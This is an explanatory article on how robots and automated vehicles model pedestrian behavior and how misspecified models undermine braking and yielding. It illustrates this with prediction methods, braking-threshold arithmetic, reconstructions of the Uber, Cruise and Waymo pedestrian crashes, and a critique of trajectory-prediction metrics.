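# How Wrong Models of Human Behavior Undermine Protective Actions by Robots and Automated Vehicles

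## What must a protective system assume about people, and when is its model misspecified?

Automated cars, delivery robots and small drones share streets, corridors and rooms with people. They need time and distance to stop, so they have to start avoiding a collision before it is certain, using software that predicts where people will be a few seconds later. Here, an *agent* is any robot, vehicle or program that predicts what people will do and acts on the prediction. A *protective intervention* is an action the agent takes to keep a person from harm, such as yielding, braking, stopping, steering away or sounding a warning. The *human model* is the set of assumptions, written by hand or learned from data, that the agent uses to predict what a person will do from what it observes.

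A protective system has to assume something about how people will move, because its sensors record only where they have been. In their survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019) assume that people are non-erratic and head for some goal in a nearly optimal way. They add that without an assumption of this kind, the prediction problem would be much harder, or even ill-posed. Most people on most streets fit this description. The model is misspecified when someone's behavior falls outside what the designers assumed, as in the fatal 2018 crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona.

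### From sensing to action

A car is travelling at 50 km/h toward a woman standing at the curb. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) take measurements many times a second. Perception software uses these to represent her as an object with a type, position and velocity, and links successive detections into a track. A prediction module uses the track to compute where she may be over the next few seconds, usually with a probability for each possibility. The planner compares candidate actions (keep speed, slow down, brake hard, move over) against that forecast and picks one, and the controller converts the choice into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle repeats as new measurements arrive.

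*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) writes the prediction step as a single function that maps observations from a recent time window to a distribution over future states, and this function is the human model. In a standard test setting, also used in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019), the software gets 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's track and must forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The car in the example covers 67 meters in those 4.8 seconds.

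*PORCA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the whole cycle with a robot scooter that crossed a crowded campus plaza in Singapore. The scooter's software estimated how likely each pedestrian was to be heading for each possible destination, and updated those probabilities with every observation. It then searched through sequences of its own future actions, using a human model to simulate how the pedestrians would move. It carried out only the first action of the best plan and replanned three times a second. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast because the next observation can correct it. But the correction must arrive while the vehicle still has room to act on it, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 meters in a third of a second.

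### The main kinds of human model

The simplest human model is constant velocity, which repeats the displacement between a person's last two measured positions for every future step. The woman at the curb is standing still, so this model predicts that she will never move. Schöller and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes and measured an average error of 0.39 meters, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 for two leading neural networks of the time that also made one forecast per person. Wang and colleagues report that learned predictors have since come to dominate the large benchmarks.

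Goal-directed models assume that a person is heading for a destination. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a quadcopter that uses a "noisily rational" model to predict where a walking person will go. The model assumes she wants to reach some location by the most direct route, and it treats detours as less probable the more heavily it penalizes them. For the woman at the curb, the software might list the shop across the street and the bus stop behind her as possible destinations, then shift probability between them as she moves. Designers can write the list and the penalties by hand or estimate the penalties from recorded paths.

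Social-force models treat pedestrians as if forces moved them. *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995), the original version, combined a pull toward the walker's desired velocity, a push away from other people and walls that weakens with distance, an attraction to things like shop windows, and a random term. Its simulated crowds formed lanes and took turns at narrow doors, much as real crowds do. Luo and colleagues object that such models reproduce crowds well but often predict individuals poorly. To use one near a robot, the designer must also decide how strongly the robot repels people in the model. One version in the survey by Rudenko and colleagues infers from gaze and past movement whether each person has noticed the robot, and sets the strength of the repulsion accordingly.

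Reciprocal-avoidance rules go further and split the responsibility for avoiding a collision between the two parties. The best-known rule, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), finds the smallest change *u* in their relative velocity that would keep them apart for a set time. Each party then changes its own velocity by at least half of *u*. If the woman steps out without having noticed the car, she won't make her half of the change, and a car that makes only its own half will remain on a collision course.

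Designers have known for years that the even split is doubtful. Luo and colleagues pointed out that pedestrians, unlike cars, can sidestep, and so gave the pedestrian more of the duty at close range. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) rejects equal shares as unrealistic even between two robots, and recomputes them from the obstacle's velocity, acceleration and distance. The robot in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) takes half the duty by default and more when a pedestrian heads straight toward it. This is the opposite of the shift that Luo and colleagues made for their scooter. Both divisions are guesses about who will give way, and the pedestrian has not agreed to either.

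Learned trajectory predictors, now mostly neural networks, need no hand-written account of why people move. Engineers train them on recorded tracks, often together with maps and the tracks of others nearby. The network then predicts what the woman at the curb will do from what people with similar tracks did next in the recordings. This works in busy junctions and plazas where simpler rules fail. But the forecast depends on the recordings, and Wang and colleagues note that these are a narrow snapshot of real behavior, however large they grow.

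Worst-case models bound what a person could do, however unlikely, by computing a reachable set, which contains every position she could occupy by a given time under stated limits on movement. Helbing and Molnár capped a walker's speed at 1.3 times the desired speed, which for their average walker gives 1.74 meters per second. After two seconds she could be anywhere within 3.5 meters, which covers most of the nearest traffic lane. A car that had to stay clear of every such disk would have to drive very slowly past any occupied sidewalk, so Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues call these predictions overly conservative in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019). The method also still depends on assumptions about people, since a person who runs leaves the disk. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) tries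 to shrink the sets by sorting recorded paths according to what the pedestrian was doing, and notes that there is no consensus on how to model pedestrians in traffic.

### What misspecification is

In statistics, a model is a collection of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) calls a model well specified if the collection includes the distribution that produces the observations, and misspecified if it does not. A human model is therefore misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the actual distribution of the person's behavior. A model that gives every possible path a nonzero probability is still misspecified if people often take a path whose probability is one in a million under every setting of the model.

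Bansal and colleagues describe a robot whose model allows a pedestrian only two destinations, when the person actually walks between them. Suppose the destinations are far away, one 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 30 degrees to the right, and the model spreads a walker's heading around the direct line to a destination with a standard deviation of 45 degrees, as theirs does. If the person walks 5 degrees left of straight ahead, each independent observation of her heading favors the left destination by a factor of about 1.16, and thirty observations favor it by about 85 to 1. Starting from even odds, the model then assigns about 99 percent probability to a destination she isn't walking to.

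Further observations only raise that figure. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that, under fairly general conditions, the probabilities of a misspecified model settle near the member of the collection with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the version for a finite list of candidates, which holds if one candidate is uniquely closest and each had some probability at the start. A sharp, stable estimate is therefore no evidence that the model is right. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) attribute the fault to the usual methods, which look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether any of them is correct.

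Several other things can spoil a forecast, and it matters which one is at work, because the remedies differ.

Random variation remains even when the model is right. Helbing and Molnár mention a walker who meets an obstacle that is equally easy to pass on either side. The correct model gives each side a probability of one half, so any single guess is wrong half the time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call this uncertainty *aleatoric*, and more data of the same sort cannot reduce it.

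With an uncertain parameter, the model has the right form but one of its values is unknown. Helbing and Molnár drew their simulated pedestrians' desired speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.34 meters per second and a standard deviation of 0.26. At those speeds, the middle 95 percent of pedestrians would take 1.9 to 4.2 seconds to cross a 3.5-meter lane. A system can't tell where in that range a pedestrian falls until she moves, but a few steps are enough to narrow it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish this uncertainty from doubt about whether the chosen class of models is right. A model is misspecified when that second doubt is justified.

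Distribution shift is a difference between the behavior in the data used to build or test a model and the behavior the model encounters in use. Schöller and colleagues trained networks on four scenes and tested them on a fifth. When the test scene was one named Hotel, most people walked at right angles to the prevailing direction in the training scenes. A basic neural network's predictions were off by 1.59 meters on average, compared with 0.27 meters for a constant-velocity model. The network had learned the layout of its training scenes, although it was given no map. Retraining on data from the new place can fix this kind of failure, but a misspecified model stays wrong after retraining because no setting of its parameters fits the behavior.

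The human model's input already contains sensor error. Suppose the woman at the curb is standing still, and the earlier of her last two measured positions is 10 centimeters too far from the road. If the measurements are 0.4 seconds apart, a constant-velocity model estimates that she is walking toward the traffic at 0.25 meters per second, and its prediction for 4.8 seconds later places her 1.2 meters too close to the road. Most benchmarks supply clean tracks, as Wang and colleagues complain, and so hide such errors.

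In practice the categories overlap. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two groups which overlap on one measured feature can separate completely once a second is added, so what counts as random depends on which features the model includes. For example, a pedestrian's step off the curb may seem random under a model that omits head orientation but become partly predictable under one that includes it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when a person acts for a reason their model leaves out, their method may explain her behavior fairly well as slight noise, and that this mistake is likelier the more flexible the model is. They expect that only a lot more human input would expose it. A robot arm that people correct by hand, as in their experiments, may get that much input, but a passing car gets only a few seconds of it.

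### When braking is worth its cost

The planner has to turn a forecast into a decision. Let *p* be the probability of a collision if the car does not brake. Needless braking costs *c*, in delay, discomfort and the risk of a rear-end crash, and a missed collision costs *C*. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision. If the car brakes, the cost falls due only when the braking was needless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If the car drives on, the expected cost is *pC*. Braking is the cheaper choice when

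*pC* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/(*c* + *C*).

If a collision counts 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The car should brake for a one-in-a-thousand danger, even though about 999 in 1,000 stops at that threshold will be needless. If braking prevented only half of the collisions, the threshold would be *c*/(*c* + *C*/2), or about 0.002. Fisac and colleagues instead set a fixed limit for their quadcopter, a 1 percent probability of collision, and leave the proper figure to whoever designs or operates the system. Their limit is equivalent to counting a collision 99 times as much as a needless detour. That ratio may suit a small drone flying at a quarter of a meter per second, but it is too low for a car.

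Because the threshold is so low, the decision depends on rare behavior, which misspecified models tend to predict worst. Suppose the woman stands 1.86 meters from the car's path. One model assumes she will stay where she is, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is half a meter, and so gives a probability of 0.0001 that she will get in the way. Suppose one in a hundred people who stand like this do step out, and the model has no term for stepping out. The true probability is then 0.01, ten times the threshold, but the model's estimate is a tenth of the threshold, so the car does not brake. Driving on has an expected loss of 10 per encounter, compared with 0.99 for braking. Over 10,000 such encounters, the expected number of collisions is a hundred, while the model predicts one.

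If the figures are reversed, so that the model's estimate is 0.01 and the true value is 0.0001, the car brakes every time. Over 10,000 encounters it prevents one collision and makes 9,999 needless stops. The average loss is about 1 per encounter, compared with 0.1 if the car had driven on. On these numbers the overestimate adds a loss of 0.9 per encounter and the underestimate adds 9, so it is better to err toward caution, provided that the loss from a needless stop is really no more than 1.

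An agent therefore has to determine whether a probability is above or below roughly one in a thousand for a person its sensors have tracked for a few seconds. This is difficult partly because the agent's model of human behavior may be wrong. When the woman does something unexpected, the agent has to judge from a short track whether this is ordinary variation or a sign that the model no longer describes her, and then decide how far to trust the next forecast.

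The people a system encounters may also differ from those in its data. If a predictor was built and tested on adults at marked crossings, its error rate is little guide to how well it will predict the behavior of children, wheelchair users or people in a city with different habits.

People also respond to the agent. If the car slows, the woman may take it as an invitation to cross, and if it edges forward, she may wait. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter is designed as if the person does not react to it, while Luo and colleagues' scooter has a particular reaction built in and depends on people reacting that way. People may also change their habits over months as they learn how such machines behave, and recordings made before the machines arrived don't capture those changes.

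## How have wrong assumptions about pedestrians led to crashes?

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go, timed to a tenth of a second.

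### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 3 meters out from the median on the car's left, walking toward the right at a place with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
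| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

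The software generated possible paths for each object from its tracking history and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object of unknown type ("other") got no goal, and the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history, so the woman's frequent reclassifications kept erasing the evidence of her movement. When one classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal assigned to her was to continue along the road.

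Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing by extrapolating from a person's velocity, but only while it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. Its human model was misspecified for the woman in this crash, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian and none of the labels it did give her came with a path across the road.

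Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers like her. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorized dummies that moved into the road. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. Yet Uber left jaywalking out of its software's list of goals.

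The prediction that the woman would stay still was especially harmful 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was partly in the car's lane and the software planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, so the plan would take the car toward where she was about to be. Three tenths of a second later, the software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around her.

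### What braking could still have done

The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding the collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would set off violent maneuvers for no reason, and needless braking does have real drawbacks.

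When the second ended, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The software never braked hard just to make an impact less severe. The braking threshold worked out earlier weighs needless stops against collisions, and this rule in effect gave no weight to reducing the speed of a collision. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

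The logged speeds put the car about 22.3 meters from the point of impact when the emergency began. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from *v*₀ to *v*, where

*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*.

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² over 22.3 m from an initial speed of 19.3 m/s (43.2 mph), it would have slowed to 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph, by the point of impact. An impact at that speed has a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. The car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, and the woman might have been partly out of its path by then.

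That calculation ignores both the jerk limit and any delay in the brakes. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have hit her before then. Its impact speed would have been about 35 mph, or slightly less because it was already slowing gently for a turn. Removing the one-second suppression alone would therefore have achieved little. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

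The Volvo could brake harder than the software allowed. Police tests at the site measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s². If the car had braked that hard as soon as the emergency began, it would have stopped in just under 21 meters, barely short of the pedestrian. Brakes take a moment to build up force, though, so the car would more likely have hit her at low speed.

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 meters away and had more than enough room to stop. It needed 28 meters when braking at 7 m/s², or 42 meters with the jerk limit included. The last chance to stop within Uber's limits came about 2.2 seconds before impact, while the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the left lane.

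### Separating the errors

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software misclassified her from the start. The wrong label need not have led to her death, because a constant-velocity model can predict motion without one. She covered roughly 9 meters between the first detection and the impact, averaging a brisk 1.6 meters per second. Given three seconds of her positions, such a model would probably have predicted that she would be in the right-hand lane when the car got there, while the car still had 50 meters to brake. Her motion was easy to extrapolate. Only her decision to walk in front of an approaching car was unusual, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine might have impaired her judgment.

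The software mispredicted the pedestrian's path because it discarded her earlier track and relied on its classification of her to predict where she was going. Uber corrected both problems. In Uber's own simulation with its September 2018 software, the car classified her correctly at 88 meters, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Because classification also improved, the simulation can't show how much the better prediction contributed by itself.

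The design of the emergency braking was a separate failure. The Volvo had factory-installed automatic braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk and found that its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 of them and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test organization, staged the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo XC90 and a dummy, the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

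That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, spent about a third of the driving time looking down toward it, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in automation, and worse when the failures are rare. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. Its one-second suppression therefore also relied on a wrong assumption about human behavior, which was that an operator working alone would be watching and would act in time without an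 alert.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, operated by General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary Cruise, ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the dragging to the software that detects collisions and determines the car's response. The software registered a sideways impact and made the car pull over out of traffic, a fallback meant to bring it to a safe position.

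The main error in the Cruise robotaxi crash concerned where the woman was and what the car had hit, rather than how she would behave. She was trapped under the car, so no model of how pedestrians walk would have helped. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. At the moment of impact, the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote staff could assess anything, and reached 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but a wheel slipping against her body triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car.

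Prediction played a part in the Cruise car's first impact with the woman. According to Koopman, 4.8 seconds before that impact, the car predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with the two colliding, but its software did not consider that possibility. The software stopped tracking her 2 seconds before the impact, although the other car had just struck her a few feet away. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented the impact, but the car first sent a braking command about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. The recall report describes the car as having "braked aggressively", but according to Koopman, it braked hard only after contact.

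Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, but the remedy changed only how they responded after a collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating, so it never officially answered the broader question.

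### When a prediction replaces the duty to yield

Before the San Francisco collision, the pedestrian had walked across the Cruise car's lane in a crosswalk. The car accelerated toward her throughout the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its learned predictor forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The forecast was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the law has no exception for drivers who expect the pedestrian to be out of the way.

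On December 30, 2024, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler published an article about the robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarizes the article. Fowler describes stepping into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, looking at the approaching Waymo and waiting to see whether it would stop. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that did not. Waymo's representatives told him that the software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. Fowler called it hubris to let that prediction override a law written to protect pedestrians.

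The predictions that Fowler would wait may well have been accurate. He did wait, partly because the cars kept coming, so a test of forecasting error would count each encounter as a success. The wrong assumption is that a car doesn't need to yield to a person who is expected to wait. This leaves no margin for a pedestrian who misjudges the car or relies on having the right of way. Fowler's record covers one person at one crossing and doesn't include the number of cars that stopped, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

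School buses present a similar problem. US traffic law requires drivers to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, whatever the children around it seem likely to do. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus with students nearby, and judged from the fleet's mileage that earlier incidents were likely. Waymo issued a software recall that December. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the corrected software was fully deployed. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. It is unclear from the public summaries whether the software failed to detect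 the bus, interpret its signals or predict what the children would do.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, during morning drop-off, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, but its front right corner hit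 her. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released these findings in March 2026.

Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* (Wessling, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns how quickly a driver reacts once the child is visible. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough before that point, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB says she got out of a car in a queue.

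A car that began braking at the same spot, with the same force, from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before it reached her, a reduction of at least 17² − 6² = 253 (in mph squared), and the square of 15 is 225. This is a rough guide, because a slower car would have met her at a different point in her run.

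A car cannot predict a child's path from tracked movement until its sensors detect the child. Before then, it can only act on assumptions about people it has not detected, for example that children are likely to be getting out of a line of cars stopped outside a school at 8:30 a.m. Answering NHTSA's question requires knowing whether Waymo's software contained such an assumption and how much it slowed the car.

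### A good average record and a specific fault

Despite these cases, Waymo's fleet record compares very favorably with that of human drivers. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the company's September 2026 analysis, which found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives that distance as 271 million miles and reports an even wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists. If 841 crashes are 82 percent of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026, and Waymo had about 185.

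An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that the advantage did not hold in the same way in Austin. The overall advantage is large and two separate analyses support it, so a pedestrian has good reason to prefer a street of Waymos to a street of human drivers.

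A fleet with such a record can still have a serious fault that the record doesn't reveal. Cruise estimated that its post-collision error could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If a fleet with Waymo's record had a fault that caused collisions at that rate, the fault would account for between 3 and 27 of the 185 injury crashes over 271 million miles. Repairing it would prevent those injuries, but it would raise the 82 percent reduction only to between 82.3 and 84.6 percent, a change that an ordinary revision of the human benchmark could hide.

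The average also combines different kinds of crash. A robotaxi does not drink, text or fall asleep, and removing those causes can outweigh a new one that no human driver would introduce, such as driving off with someone trapped underneath. Crash statistics also omit faults that don't lead to a crash. No child was in the way when the robotaxis passed the school buses, and Fowler waited at the crosswalk.

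Uber's record before the fatal Tempe crash shows that a crash count can reveal little about the risk to pedestrians. The NTSB found 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the fatal crash. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and a passing pedestrian vandalized the car in two. In the other two, Uber's cars hit a bent bollard and a parked car.

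## When does an error in predicting people become a danger?

Engineers usually judge a model of human behavior by the distance between where it predicted people would go and where they went. Like Uber's crash count, this measure can look good even when the model mispredicts the few people who are about to be in danger.

### Average and final displacement error

Suppose a predictor forecasts a person's position at *T* future moments. Let *p*ₜ be her actual position at moment *t* and *q*ₜ the forecast. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over the whole forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment:

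ADE = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*q*ₜ − *p*ₜ‖,  FDE = ‖*q*_T − *p*_T‖.

Researchers then average both figures over everyone in the test data. The standard 4.8-second forecast has 12 moments, 0.4 seconds apart.

In a hypothetical scene, 99 of 100 people standing at a curb stay there, and one walks into the road at 1.4 meters per second as soon as the forecast begins. Predictor A forecasts that everyone will stay put. It is exactly right about 99 people, but its error for the walker averages 3.64 meters and reaches 6.72 meters by the end of the forecast. Over all 100 people, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.036 meters and its final displacement error (FDE) is 0.067 meters. Predictor B forecasts the walk into the road but places everyone 10 centimeters from their true position at every moment, so its ADE and FDE are both 0.10 meters. Predictor A has lower errors on both measures, but a car that relied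 on it would not brake for the person walking into the road.

Some predictors make several guesses about what each person will do, and benchmarks often score only the guess that turned out closest. This overstates how useful the predictions are to a planner, which has to act before anyone knows which guess was right.

### Why constant velocity competed with neural networks

The constant-velocity model that Schöller and colleagues tested had the lowest average and final errors among methods that made one forecast per person. Its final displacement error (FDE) was 0.83 meters, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 for the two leading networks. For a fair comparison with networks that generate 20 varied paths, they added random changes of direction to the constant-velocity forecast, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and scored the best of 20. Its average displacement error (ADE) fell to 0.28 meters,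 compared with 0.32 for Social GAN and 0.54 for SoPhie.

The random changes affect only the direction of walking, so all 20 forecasts for a person standing still have her staying where she is. The predictor with the best average score in the study therefore cannot forecast that someone standing at a curb will step off it.

Schöller and colleagues then looked for why the networks had not done better. One reason was that the networks had learned the layout of the training scenes. When they gave a basic network relative movements instead of positions, its average error in the Hotel scene dropped from 1.59 to 0.45 meters, and rotating the training paths at random reduced it to 0.30. The networks also made little use of a person's earlier movement. The basic network's error was 0.41 meters with only the latest step as input and 0.42 with the full history. Adding even the true future positions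 of the 12 nearest neighbors did not help, which suggests that avoiding other people changed most of the recorded paths very little.

The recordings favor a simple model. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, describe the walking in them as well structured, goal-directed, cooperative and mostly made up of straight segments. In the scene Schöller and colleagues use for illustration, the worst constant-velocity forecast is for a pedestrian who suddenly turns sharply, a turn they regard as unpredictable from past movement. If they are right, a protective system must either use another cue, such as where the person is looking, or leave room for a turn it cannot predict.

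Constant velocity does much worse at predicting where a person will end up. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) compared it with a model that learned transition points from recorded paths. The learned model's predictions included the walker's final location 95 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for constant velocity. The measure may favor the learned model, which can list several destinations at once, but the scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

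Wang and colleagues report that learned predictors now lead the large benchmarks. But in a cramped room with a robot, assuming constant velocity still worked at least as well as a transformer network in a January 2026 study. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) measured average errors of 1.15 meters for constant velocity and 1.20 for the network at a site in Michigan, and 0.93 and 1.09 at a site in Toulouse. They had trained the network on a standard set of pedestrian recordings that differed greatly from the test conditions. Designers also still use the simple model. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies it to every pedestrian who walks in a straight line.

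### Does better prediction lead to better action?

Most of the difference between a good forecast and a mediocre one may not affect what a planner does. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* by using eight predictors to drive a simulated car among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Each experiment ran every predictor through 50 scenarios. One planner only avoided the predicted paths, and a more sophisticated one accounted for uncertainty and for how other road users would respond.

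Average error on fixed recordings had no significant correlation with driving performance under either planner. With the sophisticated planner, larger errors even tended to accompany better driving. The correlation became strong when Tran and colleagues measured the error while the car was driving with each predictor. A car with a different predictor drives differently, and other road users respond in ways the recordings don't show. Tran and colleagues call this the dynamics gap and attribute to it 77 percent of the mismatch between error on recordings and driving performance for the simple planner, and 70 percent for the sophisticated one. For the simple planner, scoring the best of several guesses closed 70 percent of the mismatch by itself, so the two explanations must overlap and their percentages can't be added.

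Computation speed also mattered. The table shows the sophisticated planner's driving scores with four of the predictors, in real time and with the simulation running 30 times slower to give the software more time to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction (seconds) | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM (a basic neural network) | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
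| HiVT (a transformer network) | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded paths | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.692 |

When the planner had to run in real time, the constant-velocity predictor easily performed best because it left the most time to search for a good action. Its lead over the networks almost disappeared when the planner had ample time. Faster hardware would therefore narrow the gap, so the 2023 ranking is a poor guide to which predictor to install in a car today.

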